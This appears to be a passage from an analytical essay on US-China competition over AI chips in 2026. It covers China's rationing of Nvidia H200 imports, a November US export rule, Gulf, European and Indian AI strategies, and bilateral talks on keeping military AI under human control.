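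By May 2026 Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. But in July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The H200 is especially useful for training models, and Chinese chips cannot yet match some of its capabilities. If China's leaders had mainly wanted to close the gap in AI quickly, they should have let Chinese companies buy as many H200s as the Americans would sell.

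The first deliveries of H200 chips to ByteDance and Tencent went through in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most of each allowance had to stay outside mainland China.

*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, gives the fullest account of China's rationing. Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should prefer Chinese processors for inference, which means running a model after training. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. If all ten approved firms had allowances of 100,000 each, the United States had offered up to a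 million chips, and Beijing was ready to admit less than a fifth of them.

By early November several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and two unnamed people said about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong. That second figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, since $2.4 billion would pay for 96,000 chips at $25,000 each. Many of the chips in Hong Kong may not yet count as sales, or the estimate may be too high.

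Chinese companies wanted more Nvidia chips than they were getting. By the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia chip that complies with American export rules, at a list price of over $35 billion. The Chinese state was therefore the one holding back purchases. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed a "paucity of orders" to China's effort to build its own chips.

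Official sales also understate how much American hardware Chinese developers use. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that their makers trained them on Blackwell chips, which are illegal to export to China. If so, Beijing could more easily be strict about the H200 because some companies had access to better chips by other routes.

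### Why Beijing held back

Concern about relative position does not clearly predict whether China would import more H200s or fewer. More would have narrowed the American lead in AI models soon, while fewer would keep Chinese chipmakers in business, which might narrow the American lead in chips later. Beijing seems to have given priority to its chipmakers, at least for inference, where Chinese chips were good enough. Japan made a similar choice when it decided to pay double for a fighter that its own firms would help to build.

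A government that took no interest in American gains could also have restricted chip imports if it feared losing its supply. Suppose that China needs 100 units of computing power a year for six years. If it imports freely and the United States never cuts it off, it gets 600 units. If the United States stops sales after three years, neglected Chinese chipmakers can supply only 30 units a year after that, and the total is 390. If China restricts imports from the start, its own industry grows and total supply rises steadily from 50 units in the first year to 100 in the sixth, for a total of 450.

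With these illustrative numbers, restricting imports is the better choice if the chance of a cut-off is above about 71 per cent. If the government values units in the last three years twice as highly, perhaps because it expects a crisis over Taiwan by then, the threshold falls to 43 per cent. Washington had blocked, allowed, taxed and capped various chips within four years, so Chinese officials had reason to think a cut-off quite likely. The fear of dependence that Waltz described may explain more of China's behaviour than concern about what Nvidia or the US Treasury earned.

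Fear of spying also played some part. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that the H20 chip had hidden tracking or shutdown functions, which Nvidia denied. American legislators had proposed location checks for exported chips, so the worry had some basis. But it does not explain why the official guidance treated training and running models differently, since a chip that could spy on its owner would be dangerous in either use. That distinction matches what Chinese industry can supply.

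Beijing may also have been holding out for Blackwell chips, as a state might in Fearon's account of bargaining. Evidence for or against this is hard to find. Nvidia lobbied Washington for permission to sell them, but the Trump administration did not grant it. A Chinese government that mainly wanted better American chips would also have had less reason to push its companies towards domestic ones.

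### The November tightening

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting sales of advanced chips to data centres abroad that would let Chinese customers use them remotely. Chinese companies had used this route to get around both governments. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". The next day Nvidia announced it had stopped shipping H200s and other licensed chips of the same family to China. It gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

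The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule could take between $44 billion and $62 billion off Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the following year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it would have no effect on total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the same chips. If she is right, the United States gave up little revenue for the sake of its position relative to China. For example, if a data centre serving Chinese customers would have paid 30 for a chip and the next buyer pays 29, refusing the first sale costs the seller 1. If the chips had no other buyers, the controls would be a better test of how much Washington is willing to sacrifice.

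The timing also had domestic causes. Huang had lost his post the week before, after reports of a relationship with a woman whom American authorities were investigating for possible chip smuggling, and members of Congress from both parties wanted tighter controls. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule, although the Commerce Department issued it. Commerce officials had been the ones speeding up sales. How far the United States pursued relative gains depended on who controlled the decision, as it had in the disputes with Japan.

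### Buying access or building capacity

Most other governments cannot expect to lead in AI, so they choose between buying access to American technology and paying for some capacity of their own. They also have several neighbours and rivals to watch, which, by Snidal's result, should make them less sensitive to the leader's gains.

The Gulf states bought access to American AI technology. G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had worked with Chinese suppliers but cut those ties under American pressure, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. When Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced plans for a data-centre campus that would use up to five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. The Emirati government also agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as powerful as those in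 the Emirates. That November the United States allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company, to buy up to 35,000 advanced Blackwell chips each.

The Emirates and Saudi Arabia obtained chips that China could not legally buy. In exchange, both spent money, and the Emirates also gave up Chinese partners. This weakened their position only modestly, since both have few AI engineers and armed forces that depend heavily on American weapons. These deals suggest that some states will accept technology on terms that strengthen the leader, but neither state is a rival of the United States.

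Europe and India put more emphasis on building their own capacity. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training European models. In March 2024 India's government approved a five-year programme worth about $1.25 billion. It rents out computing power at subsidised prices and supports companies that train models in Indian languages. The European gigafactory fund comes to about €44 per inhabitant, and the Indian programme to less than a dollar.

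These sums are too small to close the gap with the United States or China, but they offer protection against a supplier that raises its prices or changes its rules. The protection is limited because most of the chips for both programmes come from American companies. A European laboratory with its own model can do without an American chatbot, but it still needs an American export licence when it replaces its hardware.

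Washington has given buyers reason to take out such insurance. In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip exports to most countries, including India, the Gulf states and several members of the European Union. The Trump administration withdrew it before it took effect. The rule of November 2026 again affects third countries, since data centre operators there must now turn away Chinese customers if they want the best American chips.

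The two groups overlap, since the Gulf states are also trying to train their own models and European governments buy a great deal from American cloud companies. Differences in resources explain much of the remaining contrast. The Gulf has cheap energy and money to invest, while Europe and India have more engineers and more companies to protect. None of these states has had to decide whether to accept American military dominance in return for a payment, and many already live with that dominance.

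### China's offers to share AI

China's public proposals start from the complaint that a few countries are trying to keep AI to themselves. Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, asserting that all states have an equal right to develop and use AI and opposing barriers to this. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which China wanted to base in Shanghai. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference there in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly poorer ones, according to Asia Times (2026).

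Chinese companies have gone further than these declarations by publishing the weights of many of their best models. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers. The company cannot take the model back or monitor its use, whereas an American company can close a foreign customer's account. The trailing state's offer is therefore more reliable in the sense that the provider cannot withdraw it.

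China also had less to lose by releasing its models openly. Publishing a model slightly behind the best reveals little to the leader and attracts users who might otherwise pay an American company. Suppose a free Chinese model saves other countries 100 and costs American companies 40 in lost sales. China's position relative to the United States improves by 40 even if the Chinese company earns nothing. Generosity to third countries and concern for relative gains can therefore lead to the same policy.

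Beijing does not ask the recipients of its AI assistance to stop developing AI, and few of them could build advanced systems anyway. It wants the United States to end its controls on chips, and does not ask for a share of American profits. China's proposals claim an equal right to build the technology. A government that expected to receive an income from the United States might instead have proposed redistributing AI profits between the great powers.

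### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed to talk about AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, who called them "two leading AI powers" with a shared duty to improve AI governance. At a summit in Washington in September, they agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents and promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

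On 10 November Bessent, the lead US official on relations with China, said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rule. China's Commerce Ministry had already responded to the rule by promising countermeasures. Xi called for closer coordination so that AI would always remain "under human control", as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports from Chinese state media. The two sides had not yet settled the details of the incident channel.

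Bessent then announced that the two presidents had agreed that AI should never carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. (SI, for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more kinds of force but leaves open what counts as a major action and how either side could check that the other was complying. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under pressure might come to rely on AI's recommendations.

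The two sides have so far agreed to measures that even rivals with a high *k* can accept. An alert that prevents an accidental war benefits both about equally, as the locks on Soviet warheads did. Nothing they have announced limits how capable either side's AI may become or pays anyone to slow down. Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

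The American and Chinese governments also separate ordinary trade from technology. By November they had agreed on a framework for cutting $30 billion of tariffs and had extended a trade truce to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. George Chen, a consultant who attended the business meetings in Shenzhen, told the newspaper that it was much easier to make progress on farm trade than on chips and AI. Soybeans have little military use, so each side can ignore how much the other gains from them. *Trade in War* found the same distinction in Britain's policy during the First World War. The distinction suggests that two governments can seem unconcerned about relative gains in one negotiation even when they are preoccupied with them in another.

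Each side also has an argument that time favours it. Bessent thinks that China is "probably many years behind" in chips. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, and that further controls would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. If officials on both sides believe that time favours them, each side has reason to delay a larger bargain in the hope of better terms. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

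### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, partly because neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race. A government secretly racing for dominance would be unlikely to let its companies publish their best models. They also note that much of the lobbying for a race comes from the American technology industry, and compare it with past cases in which groups that had inside information and stood to gain from competition exaggerated a foreign threat.

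Beijing's rationing of H200s supports their view. A government that expected the decisive advance within two or three years would want every training chip it could get, because a domestic chip industry that took six years to mature would come too late. Beijing's willingness to wait suggests that it doubts either that superintelligence is close or that being first would matter much.

It is uncertain whether China is racing to build superintelligence. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an American programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI, assuming there was a race to win. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. A month earlier Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, had publicly named it as his company's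 goal. Liao says that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, which does not require superintelligence.

It is also hard to tell whether a state does not want to race or cannot. China was short of the best chips throughout this period, so its laboratories might have looked much the same whatever its leaders wanted. The guidance on H200s made an exception for training, the use that matters most in a race, and companies could rent more computing power abroad until Washington moved against this. Beijing may have rationed imports because it believed that smuggled chips and overseas data centres would cover the most urgent needs.

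A better test may come if Washington again offers China large numbers of chips suited to training while the overseas route stays closed. If Chinese officials still turned most of them away, it would be hard to argue that they were trying to win a short race. If they suddenly admitted hundreds of thousands, they would be putting speed ahead of their own chip industry, and American officials would probably notice within weeks.
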